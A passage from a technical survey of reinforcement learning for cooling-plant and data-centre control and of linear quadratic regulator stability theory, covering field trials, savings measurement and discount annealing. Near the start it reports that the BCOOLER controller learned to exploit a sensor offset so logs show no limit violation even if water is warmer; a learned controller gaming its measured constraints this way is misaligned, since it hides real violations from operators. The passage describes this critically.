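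BCOOLER stayed within the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and the engineers later relaxed them. The claim that occupants were equally comfortable rests on these limits, so it depends on accurate sensors. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, and BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47°F so that the pipe sensor read 45°F, the highest temperature allowed. This saves energy safely if the pipe sensor is right, but if it reads low, the water is warmer than the limit and the log shows no violation.

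Alternating the controllers daily also meant that every BCOOLER day began from conditions left by the rule-based controller, so the trial could not reveal a drift that takes several days to build up.

### Two server rooms with a controller for each air unit

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report longer uninterrupted runs. During 2024 they tested a learned policy in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The rooms have 11 and 10 air-cooling units, which blow air across pipes of chilled water. In the baseline, each unit had a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adjusts its output according to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

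Zhan and colleagues trained the policy entirely on logs covering 20 and 15 months (about 180,000 and 140,000 samples), without exploring on the real system or in simulation. Meta instead trains the policy for its own data centres in a simulator, because learning online could cause unsafe temperatures (*simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024).

The logs cover a narrow range of actions because the PID settings seldom changed. To generalize from them, Zhan and colleagues fit a neural dynamics model that includes the layout of sensors and air units, and penalize it when its predictions forward and backward in time disagree. The policy then maximizes an estimated value, with a penalty for departing from logged actions. This penalty discourages actions that the data do not cover, whereas SPIBB forbids them.

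The temperature limit is also a penalty. The air in the cold aisles, which the servers draw in, should stay below 25°C. Before weighting, the penalty for each sensor is 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above, so a large enough energy saving can outweigh a small violation. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may not ensure safety in some special conditions.

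The policy averages its last five outputs to smooth them, then writes fan speeds and valve openings directly to the units. The paper describes no rule for returning control to the PID controllers. The operator limited the risk by letting the policy control four units per room at first, then six, then all of them, and keeping the others under PID control in the meantime.

The table gives the energy used by all the air units in a room as a percentage of the energy used by its servers.

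| Dates in 2024 | Units under the learned policy | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 6 May | none | 4.42, 4.32 | 6.03, 6.04 |
| 7 to 9 May | 4 | 3.62 to 3.68 | 5.16 to 5.19 |
| 23 to 29 September | 6 | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| 30 October to 1 November (B), 11 to 12 November (A) | all | 3.40 | 4.85 |

Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21 per cent, without confidence intervals. Their policy mostly slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly. Fan power grows with the cube of speed, so a fan running 20 per cent slower uses about half the power.

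This comparison is weaker than the one at the chiller plants, where the controllers ran on alternating days. Zhan and colleagues selected periods with similar server loads, but the 21 per cent figure for room A matches a comparison between 24 hours under the policy in November and seven and a half hours of PID control in May. The May runs are closer together in time and give 14 to 18 per cent. In room B, the policy also controlled four units for 14 days, followed by 14 days of PID control. The policy used less energy than PID control at every server load, and both kept the cold aisles below 25°C.

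Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations over about 2,000 hours in total. If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as 13 a year, at 95 per cent confidence.

Zhan and colleagues compared their method with other learning algorithms only on a small test rig with 22 servers, because exceeding the temperature limit was unacceptable in the data centre. Two of the other algorithms kept energy use low but let the air temperature rise above the rig's limit of 22°C. Zhan and colleagues' policy never exceeded the limit in six-hour runs at each load.

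### What the savings figures include

A measured saving also depends on which equipment the meter covers. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulate a building in which a new controller heats one quarter of the floor area. It saves $1.83 there over five days, mostly by keeping that area cooler. Heat flows in from the other rooms, which cost $1.21 more to heat, so the real saving is $0.62. Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 reported trials that controlled only part of the building, and none of these explicitly corrected for this effect.

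The server-room table avoids this error within each room because it includes every air unit, but it omits the chillers that supply the cold water. Opening the valves further could shift some of the cooling work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in pump speed or water temperature, but they did not report the chillers' energy use. The air units also use little power, so the largest saving in room B is only about 1.2 per cent of what the servers consume. Luo and colleagues measured the chiller plant but not the fans that distribute cool air, which may need more power when the water is warmer.

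A more recent trial shows how uncertain measured savings can be. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned policy on the heat pump of an occupied house for a month. It used 20.9 per cent less heating energy than a constant setpoint (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 38.3 per cent). The policy also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a dynamics model and replans at every step, saved 18.1 per cent over another month. The intervals overlap too much to show which controller saved more.

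Most of the other figures come from parties with an interest in the outcome. Everyone who wrote the chiller-plant paper worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, and the data centre company Global Data Solutions co-authored and partly funded the server-room study. FLUIX AI (2026), which sells cooling software, announced that a data centre had contracted to keep its system in continuous autonomous control, but this is a press release rather than a controlled trial.

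The best-known claim is Google's 2016 report of a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), later work criticized the report for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, and it describes the chiller-plant evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns operators that reported savings may be a poor guide to savings at their own sites.

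Taken at face value, the two deployments show an average energy saving at four installations under the weather and loads of the trials. This is evidence for the improvement claim with ζ = 0, but only under those conditions, and operators have no stated probability that the saving will continue next year.

### Difficulties on the chiller plants

Luo and colleagues list six difficulties, most of which would also violate an assumption in the theorems on policy improvement:

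- They had little data and no simulator, so they could not reliably test whether a change to the software had helped.
- Facility managers had never written their constraints down as inequalities. Some combinations ruled out every action.
- The plant changed during the trial as sensors drifted, equipment became dirty and engineers altered the control software.
- BCOOLER had to choose an action within a minute, although the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of settings.
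- Some plants can cool water without running the compressors in cold weather, and this mode has different actions and limits.
- A change in water flow takes effect within five minutes, but the order in which chillers start affects their wear over weeks.

A fixed rule governs the chillers because each chiller may switch at most once in two hours, and a network with a 15-minute horizon cannot account for that limit.

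### Why stability matters less in these plants

Heat flows from warm places to cold ones, so a room settles at some temperature even without control. In Khabbazi and Kircher's example, the room has a time constant of two hours. If heating and outdoor conditions stay fixed, the gap between its temperature and the final one shrinks by about 4 per cent every five minutes. A bounded error in the control action therefore produces a bounded error in temperature. In the plant x′ = 2x + u, by contrast, the state can grow without limit.

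Even when the closed loop is stable, the final temperature may be high enough to damage the equipment. In the same room, each extra kilowatt of heat raises it by about 7.4°C, and the servers in Zhan and colleagues' rooms produce more than 500 kilowatts. Because of this risk, the trials report violations of temperature limits rather than convergence to a target.

Feedback can also destabilize a system that is stable on its own. Suppose the deviation from a target temperature follows x′ = 0.96x + u, with actions limited to between −1 and 1. The policy u = −2x overcorrects, so small deviations change sign and grow by 4 per cent at each step. The action limit stops the growth, but the deviation then swings between about 0.51 and −0.51 indefinitely. In a real plant this would waste energy and wear out equipment. Averaging actions and limiting switching make such swings less likely, but averaging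 also adds a delay, which can cause oscillation.

The inner control loops further protect the chiller plants. The chiller's own controller tracks the setpoint, whichever policy chooses it, so the neural networks do not have to stabilize the fast dynamics inside the machine. The setpoint must also lie between 40 and 52°F. Zhan and colleagues' policy replaces the PID controllers on the units it runs, so it relies more on the slow response of the room and the limited range of the fans and valves.

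Slow dynamics also give people time to intervene. An operator who switches a cooling plant back to the old rules can usually expect the temperature to recover. In a simple model of a standing robot, a one-metre pole with its mass at the top, a small lean grows by a factor of 2.7 every 0.32 seconds, and a robot that has started to fall may already be outside the baseline controller's region of attraction. Aircraft designs that are unstable without control also leave an operator little time to notice a fault.

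## The linear quadratic regulator, where lower cost implies stability

The operator of a cooling plant usually has time to switch back to the old rules. The system x′ = 2x + u doubles its state at every step without control, so its operator needs a proof of stability before trying a new policy. If the cost is undiscounted, proving that the policy improves on the baseline also proves that it keeps the system stable. The same holds for linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problems in general. These have linear dynamics, x′ = Ax + Bu, and a cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu per step, where the matrices Q and R weight the state and the action. The optimal policy is also linear, u = −Kx, and a designer who knows A and B can compute it.

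### Finite cost as a proof of stability

Under the policy u = −kx, the plant x′ = 2x + u becomes x′ = (2 − k)x. With cost x² + u², each step costs (1 + k²)x², and the squared state changes by a factor of (2 − k)² per step. The geometric series gives a total cost, per unit of x₀², of

J(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (2 − k)²).

The series converges only if 2 − k lies strictly between −1 and 1. The cost is therefore finite for k between 1 and 3, and these are exactly the gains that stabilize the plant. The baseline, k = 1.5, has a cost of 4.333, and the optimum, k ≈ 1.618, has a cost of 4.236. Policies of this form that do at least as well as the baseline, with J(k) ≤ 4.333, all have k between 1.5 and 1.75, so they at least halve the state at every step.

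The cost alone also gives a stability margin. Each step costs at least x², so if the closed loop multiplies the state by m at each step, the total cost is at least 1/(1 − m²). A total cost of at most 4.333 therefore means that |m| is at most 0.88.

With several state variables, a finite total cost forces the state to zero as long as Q penalizes every direction. A single divergent starting state with positive probability makes the average cost infinite, so a failure can't go unnoticed in the average as it could with bounded costs. The starting states only have to span the state space.

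If the cost were u² alone, zero control would minimize it and the plant would diverge. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) point out in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that Q may still give zero weight to some state directions under an additional observability condition, which means roughly that every part of the state eventually affects the cost.

### Policy iteration

For these problems, policy iteration alternates between computing the current policy's total cost, Px², and choosing in each state the action that minimizes the one-step cost plus P times the square of the next state. Kleinman published a method of this kind for continuous time in 1968, and Hewer published one for discrete time in 1971.

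On this plant, minimizing x² + u² + P(2x + u)² over u gives the gain k = 2P/(1 + P). The baseline has P = 4.333, so one iteration gives k = 1.625 and a cost of 4.2364, which closes 99.7 per cent of the gap between the baseline's cost and the optimum.

One inequality proves both improvement and stability. Let ℓ′(x) be the step cost of the new policy and x′ the next state. The old action was available to the new policy, so the minimum cannot be larger than the old policy's total:

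ℓ′(x) + P(x′)² ≤ Px².

Rearranging this inequality shows that Px² falls by at least ℓ′(x) at every step, so the old policy's cost is a Lyapunov function for the new closed loop. Summing it over time shows that the new policy's total cost is at most the old one's. With several state variables, xᵀPx replaces Px².

The argument requires the initial policy to have a finite cost. Under the policy that does nothing, the cost equation P = 1 + 4P still has a solution, P = −1/3, but a cost cannot be negative. If the algorithm continues from this value, it gets k = −1, then −0.667, and converges to −0.618, which multiplies the state by 2.618 at every step. The optimal P satisfies P² − 4P − 1 = 0. This is an instance of the Bellman equation, which sets the optimal cost from a state equal to the lowest sum of one step's cost and the optimal cost from the next state. The quadratic has two roots, and the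 optimal P is 4.236, but the algorithm converges to the other root, −0.236.

*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) shows that under standard conditions, the Bellman equation for a linear system with n states has at least (2n choose n) solutions, only one of which gives a stable closed loop. There are 2 solutions for one state and at least 184,756 for ten. The paper also shows that learning methods based on value functions can converge to an unstable solution. It proposes a network whose output is always positive, which rules out the wrong root here.

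Bradtke, Ydstie and Barto gave policy iteration a model-free form in 1994, using Q-learning. For a fixed policy on this plant, the cost of taking action u and then following the policy is

(1 + 4P)x² + 4Pxu + (1 + P)u².

A learner that does not know the dynamics can fit the three coefficients to recorded transitions. The next k is then half the coefficient of xu divided by the coefficient of u². The learner has to vary its actions, because if u is always −kx, then x², xu and u² are proportional to each other and the data determine only one combination of the coefficients. Learning from the log of a deterministic baseline fails here for the same reason as in SPIBB. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) describes the 1994 guarantee as asymptotic, so the guarantee gives no number of samples after which the next policy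 is certain to be stabilizing.

### Policy gradient near the edge of stability

Policy gradient methods adjust K in the direction that lowers the cost most steeply. Fazel and colleagues show that this problem is hard because, with three or more states, two controllers can both have finite cost while their average has infinite cost. But they prove that the gap between a policy's cost and the optimal cost is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient. The gradient can therefore vanish only at the optimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to it from any stabilizing start.

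The size of a safe step depends on how close the policy is to instability. At k = 1.5 the slope of J is about −1.8, while at k = 1.05 the cost is 21.6 and the slope is about −400. A step of 0.01 times the gradient moves k from 1.5 to 1.518, but from 1.05 it overshoots the whole stabilizing range and lands at about 5. Fazel and colleagues therefore make the step size smaller when the starting policy's cost is higher. For the natural policy gradient, a rescaled version related to TRPO, the step is inversely proportional to

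‖R‖ + ‖B‖² C(K₀)/μ,

where C(K₀) is the starting policy's cost and μ measures how widely the starting states are spread. On this plant, a start at k = 1.05 requires a step about four times smaller than a start at 1.5. Policy iteration corresponds to a further rescaling that needs no such reduction.

A model-free learner must also estimate the gradient. The method that Fazel and colleagues analyse adds small random changes to K, runs each altered policy for a fixed number of steps and compares the costs. At k = 1.05, a change of 0.1 in the wrong direction makes the state grow by 5 per cent per step. The random changes must therefore be smaller near the edge of stability too, which makes the cost differences harder to measure. An error in the estimated gradient also moves k by the error times the step size, and at k = 1.05 a move of 0.05 in the wrong direction is enough to lose stability.

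Fazel and colleagues prove that a number of runs polynomial in the relevant quantities suffices with probability greater than 1 − e⁻ᵈ for d states. This bound is 99.995 per cent for ten states but only 63 per cent for one. Their theorem also assumes that the initial controller is stabilizing, and such a controller may be difficult to find for an unknown plant.

### A 2 per cent gain that becomes divergence

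So far, lower cost has meant lower cost on the real plant. Now suppose the motor's strength is uncertain, so the plant is x′ = 2x + bu, with a nominal value of b = 1. The baseline stabilizes the plant for b between 0.667 and 2. The policy k = 1.618, optimal at b = 1, stabilizes it for b between 0.618 and 1.854. Costs in the table are again per unit of x₀².

| Input gain b | Baseline: state multiplied by | Baseline: cost | k = 1.618: state multiplied by | k = 1.618: cost |
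| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.65 | 1.03 | infinite | 0.95 | 35.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.33 | 0.38 | 4.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 3.47 | −0.43 | 4.43 |
| 1.9 | −0.85 | 11.7 | −1.07 | infinite |

At b = 1.9, the system diverges under the new policy, even though that policy's cost on the nominal model is about 2 per cent lower than the baseline's. The new policy reacts more strongly to the state, so it is stable with some motors that are too weak for the baseline but unstable with some strong motors that the baseline can handle.

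The robust baseline regret argument still applies here. If the baseline stabilizes every model in the uncertainty set, so does any policy that is at least as good on every model. However, this requirement may rule out any improvement. The baseline is optimal at b ≈ 1.09, so no policy can improve on it across a set that contains that value. If b is between 0.95 and 1.05, k = 1.55 has a lower cost than the baseline on every model, but the nominal optimum has a slightly higher cost than the baseline at b = 1.05.

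### Error bounds and robust synthesis

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a complete procedure for unknown A and B. The procedure runs N short experiments from x = 0 with random inputs, fits A and B by least squares, and bounds the error in each estimate. It then searches for a controller that stabilizes every model within those bounds and minimizes an upper limit on its worst-case cost.

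The stability test at the centre of the method is simple for one state. If the policy u = −kx multiplies the state by m on the estimated model, it stabilizes the true plant whenever

(error in a) + k × (error in b) < 1 − |m|,

where a is the coefficient of x. If a is known, the policy k = 1.618 passes for errors in b below 0.382, the baseline for errors below 0.333, and k = 2 for errors below 0.5. For an error of up to 0.4, a designer could choose k = 1.8, which tolerates 0.444 and costs 4.42 on the nominal model, about 4 per cent more than the optimum.

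Any controller that meets the constraint stabilizes every model in the set, even if the search stops before it finds the best one. This is an advantage over TRPO and ARMOR, whose guarantees depend on how well an optimization is solved. Dean and colleagues report that in simulation, controllers designed ignoring model error were often unstable even with plenty of data, while their method found a stabilizing controller from few observations.

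Their bound on cost is less helpful to an operator who already has a good baseline. In the form that Mania and colleagues give, if the errors in A and B are both at most ε, the excess over the optimal cost is at most about

10(1 + ‖K*‖)Ψε

as a fraction of that cost. K* is the optimal gain, and Ψ is the largest factor by which the optimal closed loop can amplify a disturbance. On the plant x′ = 2x + u this comes to 42ε, and it applies only for ε up to 0.047. The baseline costs just 2.3 per cent more than the optimum, so the bound certifies an improvement over it only if ε is below about 0.0005.

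Dean and colleagues' general error bound is also conservative. With noise and test inputs of equal size and 90 per cent confidence, it requires about 2 million experiments to guarantee an error of at most 0.047 in b, and about 15 billion to guarantee 0.0005. By the usual least-squares formula, about 1,200 experiments should be enough for 0.047. Dean and colleagues therefore also estimate the errors with a bootstrap, in which they simulate new data from the fitted model many times, refit the model each time and record how much the estimates vary. For safety-critical systems, they recommend the proved bounds.

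The analysis also shows that an unstable plant is easier to identify, because it amplifies the test inputs. After five steps of x′ = 2x + u, the bound on the error in a is about 26 times smaller than the bound on the error in b. But unstable plants are harder to control, so needing less data to identify them may not reduce the final cost.

### Certainty equivalence

The simpler method, certainty equivalence, treats the estimated model as exact and uses the controller that is optimal for that model. Mania and colleagues prove that, once ε is small enough, the excess cost is proportional to ε² rather than ε, because the cost is flat at the optimum and a small error in the gain has only a second-order effect. Since ε shrinks as 1/√N, the excess cost shrinks as 1/N, compared with 1/√N under the bound for robust synthesis.

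Suppose the true b is 1 and only the estimate of b is wrong. An error of 0.05 raises the cost by about 0.8 per cent, and an error of 0.1 raises it by about 3 per cent. Certainty equivalence stabilizes the plant if the estimate is between about 0.51 and 1.73, but beats the baseline only if the estimate is between about 0.92 and 1.09.

The theorem itself covers a much smaller range of ε. One of its constants is the ninth power of a number that is 5.2 on this plant, so the guarantee applies only for ε below about 0.00004, less than a thousandth of what robust synthesis allows. Mania and colleagues conclude that robust methods matter when uncertainty is moderate, and that certainty equivalence performs better once the model is accurate.

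An operator can combine the two by computing the certainty-equivalent controller and then applying Dean and colleagues' stability test to it. On this plant, the test would guarantee stability for errors in b up to 0.382, without requiring the error to be below the theorem's tiny threshold.

### How much data model-free methods need

*Single Timescale Actor-Critic Method to Solve the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Zhou and Lu, 2022) compares how many samples several methods need. Its own actor-critic method alternates between improving a policy and updating an estimate of that policy's value. In the table, e is the permitted excess over the optimal cost. The last row follows from the 1/N rate of Mania and colleagues.

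| Method | Samples grow like | Increase when e falls from 0.1 to 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor-critic method from 2019 | e⁻⁵ | 100,000 times |
| Robust synthesis with a learned model | e⁻² | 100 times |
| Zhou and Lu's actor-critic method | e⁻¹ log(1/e)² | 40 times |
| Actor-critic method from 2021 | e⁻³ᐟ² | 32 times |
| Certainty equivalence with a learned model | e⁻¹ | 10 times |

By this measure, the best model-free method is nearly as efficient as the best model-based one. But the rates omit constants that depend on the number of states, and counting unknowns suggests that these constants favour model-based methods. A model with n states and p actions has n(n + p) unknown coefficients, and each transition supplies n equations, so without noise n + p transitions are enough. The quadratic function used in Q-learning has (n + p)(n + p + 1)/2 coefficients, and each transition supplies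 only one equation. With ten states and two actions, the model needs 12 transitions and the Q-function 78. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) uses asymptotic analysis to compare the methods as the number of samples grows without limit.

### When a learned latent model is enough

For a system with many states, designers often learn a smaller latent model and control that instead. Whether the controller stabilizes the real system depends on what the encoder leaves out. Suppose the real system is x₁′ = 2x₁ + u and x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + u, and the encoder keeps only x₂. The latent model z′ = 0.5z + u predicts every future value of z perfectly. But a controller that uses only z cannot stabilize the real system, because x₁ doubles at every step whatever its gain.

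Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, prove that this can happen with a common type of training, in which the model learns only to predict its own latent states. For any number of prediction steps, some of the models with the lowest possible error leave out unstable directions. Training the model to reconstruct the full state from its predictions avoids the problem, provided it predicts far enough ahead. In the example, a starting value of 1 for x₁ grows to 32 after five steps, so a model without x₁ would have a very large reconstruction error. Lutkus and colleagues also construct systems for which reconstructing only one step ahead isn't enough, because no gain that stabilizes the latent model also stabilizes the real system.

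For linear systems, a controller designed on a sufficiently well-trained latent model provably stabilizes the original system if the latent state has enough dimensions for every direction that does not decay by itself. The theorem assumes that training finds a global minimum and that the encoder sees the full state. It applies to a controller chosen to limit the amplification of disturbances, and it does not compare that controller's cost with a baseline's.

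Lutkus and colleagues also simulated a flexible arm with 40 state variables and one unstable direction. They trained one neural model of each type on 2,000 two-second trajectories. The controller from the reconstructing model returned the bent arm to upright. The other model had left out the unstable direction, and under its controller the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

### Discount factors that preserve stability

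With discounting, the inequality that proved stability in policy iteration becomes ℓ′(x) + γP(x′)² ≤ Px², which allows P(x′)² to exceed Px² as long as it is below Px²/γ. On the plant x′ = 2x + u with γ = 0.1, one iteration from the baseline changes k from 1.5 to 0.5. The discounted cost falls from 3.33 to 1.61, but the state grows by half at every step.

Postoyan and colleagues showed in 2017 that optimal policies regain their stability properties when γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the plant. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse and colleagues give an example in which doing nothing is stable and the optimal policy sometimes isn't:

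x₁′ = −0.97x₁ + 2u,
x₂′ = 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u,

with a cost of 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u² per step. Without control, both states eventually decay. For γ between 0.02 and 0.12, the optimal policy has a discounted cost no higher than that of doing nothing from any start, but it makes the system unstable. Its reaction to x₂ changes x₁, which then affects x₂ almost fourfold one step later, and at these values of γ the later cost has too little weight. The optimal policy is stable for every other γ, so raising γ from 0 first destabilizes the system and then makes it stable again.

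Simple tests based on the optimal cost can miss much of the safe range of γ. In this example, the test that each step's cost exceeds (1 − γ) times the remaining discounted cost succeeds only when γ is at least 0.97. A new condition from de Brusse and colleagues succeeds from 0.30, and their exact condition covers the whole range. All three are satisfied at γ = 0.99.

de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024), in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, use discounting to begin from a policy that is not stabilizing. The initial policy only needs a finite discounted cost. If γ is also above a threshold, and minimizing the cost drives the state towards the target, policy iteration produces stabilizing policies after a finite number of iterations that can be calculated in advance. The result covers nonlinear systems without noise.

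The plant x′ = 1.1x + u with γ = 0.8 meets these conditions. With u = 0, the state grows by 10 per cent per step, but the discounted cost is finite, at 31.25x₀². The first iteration gives u = −1.06x, which shrinks the state to about 4 per cent of its size in one step. For the plant x′ = 2x + u, u = 0 has finite cost only if γ < 0.25, but the optimal policy is stabilizing only if γ > 1/3, so no fixed discount factor satisfies both requirements.

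If γ has to stay low, the designer can require stability at every update. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse and colleagues propose a version of policy iteration that does this while lowering the discounted cost. On the plant x′ = 2x + u with γ = 0.1, a stabilizing policy can cut the cost from the baseline's 3.33 to nearly 2.22, but only by bringing k close to 1, the edge of the stabilizing range. At k = 1.05 the cost is 2.31, and a motor 5 per cent weaker than expected makes the state diverge.

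## Learning to stabilize an unknown system without a starting controller

Fazel and colleagues' policy gradient method needs a stabilizing controller to start from, and they left open the problem of finding one. A working baseline can fill that role, but a new machine may not have one, and an existing baseline can stop stabilizing a machine after the machine changes.

On the plant x′ = 2x + u, every policy u = −kx with k outside the range from 1 to 3 has an infinite undiscounted cost. A learner that starts at k = 0 and tries k = 0.1 and k = −0.1 gets an infinite cost both times, so it can't tell which change helped. Stopping each run after 20 steps makes the costs finite, but the slope of the 20-step cost is about −7 × 10¹² at k = 0 and −1.8 at k = 1.5, so no single step size works at both points.

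### Raising the discount factor in stages

*Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) solves the problem with a method called discount annealing. Discounting a linear system's cost by γ is equivalent to multiplying A and B by √γ, so if γ is small enough, applying no control has a finite cost and policy gradient can start from there. For the plant x′ = 2x + u, this requires γ below 1/4.

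The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Improve the policy by policy gradient until its discounted cost is within d of the minimum, where d is the number of state variables.
2. Keep the policy fixed and search for a larger γ at which its cost is between 2.5 and 8 times as high.

Once γ reaches 1, the algorithm improves the policy one last time and stops. In the second step, the lower limit ensures progress, and the upper limit keeps γ away from the value at which the policy's cost becomes infinite.

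Suppose the learner starts at γ = 0.2 and solves each discounted problem exactly. Doing nothing has a discounted cost of 5x₀², and the best policy, k = 0.618, has a discounted cost of 2.24x₀². Under that policy the state still grows by 38 per cent per step, but the discounted cost is finite for any γ up to 0.52. The second step allows a new γ between 0.39 and 0.48. The table continues from γ = 0.45, with costs in multiples of x₀².

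| γ | k at the start | Cost at the start | k after improvement | Cost after improvement | State multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.618 | 2.24 | 1.38 |
| 0.45 | 0.618 | 9.83 | 1.213 | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.213 | 6.49 | 1.618 | 4.24 | 0.38 |

The second policy already stabilizes the plant. Its undiscounted cost is less than 2.5 times its cost at γ = 0.45, so the learner can go straight to γ = 1.

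A designer who doesn't know B can't choose cost weights in advance that make it safe to skip the stages and solve one heavily discounted problem. At γ = 0.2, lowering the action penalty from u² to 0.01u² makes the discounted optimum stable on this plant, but if the motor is ten times weaker than expected, the state again grows by 38 per cent per step. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They fix a matrix A with one unstable direction and show that for any weights, and any γ small enough to allow a start from zero, some B makes the discounted optimum unstable.

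### What the theorems guarantee

For linear systems without noise, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends with a policy under which

‖xₜ‖ ≤ √(2T) × e^(−t/(4T)) × ‖x₀‖,

where T is the optimal undiscounted cost, averaged over starting states whose squared length is d. The number of rounds is at most 64T⁴ log(1/γ₀), where γ₀ is the initial discount factor. Each round needs a number of cost and gradient estimates that is polynomial in T, in the sizes of A and B, and in the cost of doing nothing at γ₀. The estimates may contain errors if these are polynomially small. To choose γ₀, the designer also has to know a limit on how fast the uncontrolled system can grow.

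On the plant x′ = 2x + u, T is 4.236. With γ₀ = 0.2, the theorem's bound is about 33,000 rounds, while the example above took three. The guaranteed convergence rate is about 6 per cent per step, but the final policy shrinks the state by 62 per cent per step.

The final policy's cost is within d of the optimum, so its shortfall against any baseline is at most d. Here d = 1, so the cost is at most 5.24, compared with 4.33 for the halving policy. The permitted shortfall ζ is about 0.9, and a tighter stopping rule would reduce it. This limit applies only to the final policy. In the first round of the example, every policy the learner runs as it moves from k = 0 to k = 0.618 is unstable.

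The result for nonlinear systems is local. If the dynamics are smooth near the target, the same algorithm returns a policy that converges exponentially from any start within a distance of

r/(8βT²),

where r is the radius in which the smoothness condition holds, β limits how quickly the slope of the dynamics changes, and T now refers to the linear approximation at the target. If that approximation is x′ = 2x + u and both constants are 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.007. Training must also use starting states close enough to the target for the linear approximation to be accurate.

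### Balancing a simulated pole

Perdomo and colleagues tested the method on a cart-pole, a cart that moves sideways to balance a hinged pole. They started each run at a distance r from the upright position, counting both the positions and velocities of the cart and pole. In 20 trials, with r between 0.1 and 0.7, the method always found a stabilizing policy within nine rounds.

They also measured the radius of the largest ball of starting states from which the pole returned to upright. Training at r = 0.1 gave a radius of about 0.70, the same as the exact LQR policy for the linearized system, and training at r = 0.7 gave 0.77 to 0.78. These regions of attraction are far larger than the theorem suggests. A robust design for the linearized system, which limits the effect of the worst disturbance, reached only 0.51. But that design has a different purpose, so its smaller region doesn't mean the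 learned policy copes better with disturbances or model errors.

When r was about 0.75, some runs diverged even with the dynamics scaled down. In those runs the cost had no gradient, so the algorithm could not continue.

The test used more knowledge of the model than the theorem requires. Perdomo and colleagues computed gradients by differentiating through the simulator's equations rather than estimating them from differences in cost, and they used the linearized dynamics to choose γ₀.

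### When the controller cannot measure the whole state

Many controllers receive only some of the state variables, such as a pole's angle without its velocity. In *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the policy is u = −Ky, where y = Cx is the current measurement. The stabilizing values of K may then form several separate regions, and the gradient can vanish far from the optimum. The algorithm therefore ends each round when the estimated gradient is small, without trying to bring the cost close to its minimum, and then raises γ by an amount that depends on the policy's cost.

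The rule for raising γ is easy to derive for a system with one state variable. Suppose each step costs at least x² and the policy multiplies the state by m. The discounted cost J, per unit of x₀², is then at least 1/(1 − γm²), so γm² is at most 1 − 1/J. The cost therefore stays finite if the learner multiplies γ by any factor below J/(J − 1). In the earlier example, J = 2.24 after the first round, so γ could rise from 0.2 to almost 0.36. Zhang and colleagues use a smaller increase to allow for errors in the estimated cost.

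Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a stabilizing policy with high probability if the cost stays below a single limit at every point where a round might end. Without such a limit, the increases in γ could become so small that γ never reaches 1. This assumption concerns the unknown system, and they verify it only for a narrow class of systems with one input and one unstable direction. Their linearized cart-pole is outside this class, but γ still reached 1 within 150 rounds in all ten simulated runs.

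Their other test was a three-state system inside the class. They used 40 pairs of runs for each gradient estimate, and all 20 trials succeeded. The formula in their theorem requires more than 10¹⁵ pairs for the same system.

### Unstable exploration on a real machine

Discount annealing requires resetting the machine repeatedly to chosen or random starting states and running it many times under policies that do not stabilize it. At γ = 0.2, the uncontrolled plant x′ = 2x + u must run for 21 steps to accumulate 99 per cent of its discounted cost. By the last step, the state is about a million times its starting value, so a deviation of one millimetre has grown to one kilometre. A real machine would reach a mechanical stop or its motor's limit long before that, and the linear theory would no longer apply.

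For nonlinear systems, discounting the cost is no longer equivalent to scaling the dynamics, so the theorem requires runs in which the next state is multiplied by √γ at every step. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible on a physical system and assume a software simulator.

The method also needs many runs. With the cart-pole test's settings, nine rounds of 200 gradient steps, at 5,000 runs per step, require 9 million runs. Each run covers 50 seconds of simulated time, for a total of about 14 years. These settings were not tuned, and at r = 0.1 fewer gradient steps and shorter runs were enough, but nine rounds would still require about a year of simulated time.

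Training in a simulator reintroduces model error, since the guarantee then applies only to the simulated system. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) extends discount annealing to several sampled models, and the final policy stabilizes all of them. For the earlier plant x′ = ax + u with a between 1.6 and 2.4, γ₀ would have to be below 0.17 to account for the fastest-growing model. But the guarantee applies only to the sampled models, so a designer would still need a separate stability margin for the rest of the uncertainty set.

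### The start-up cost of a single run

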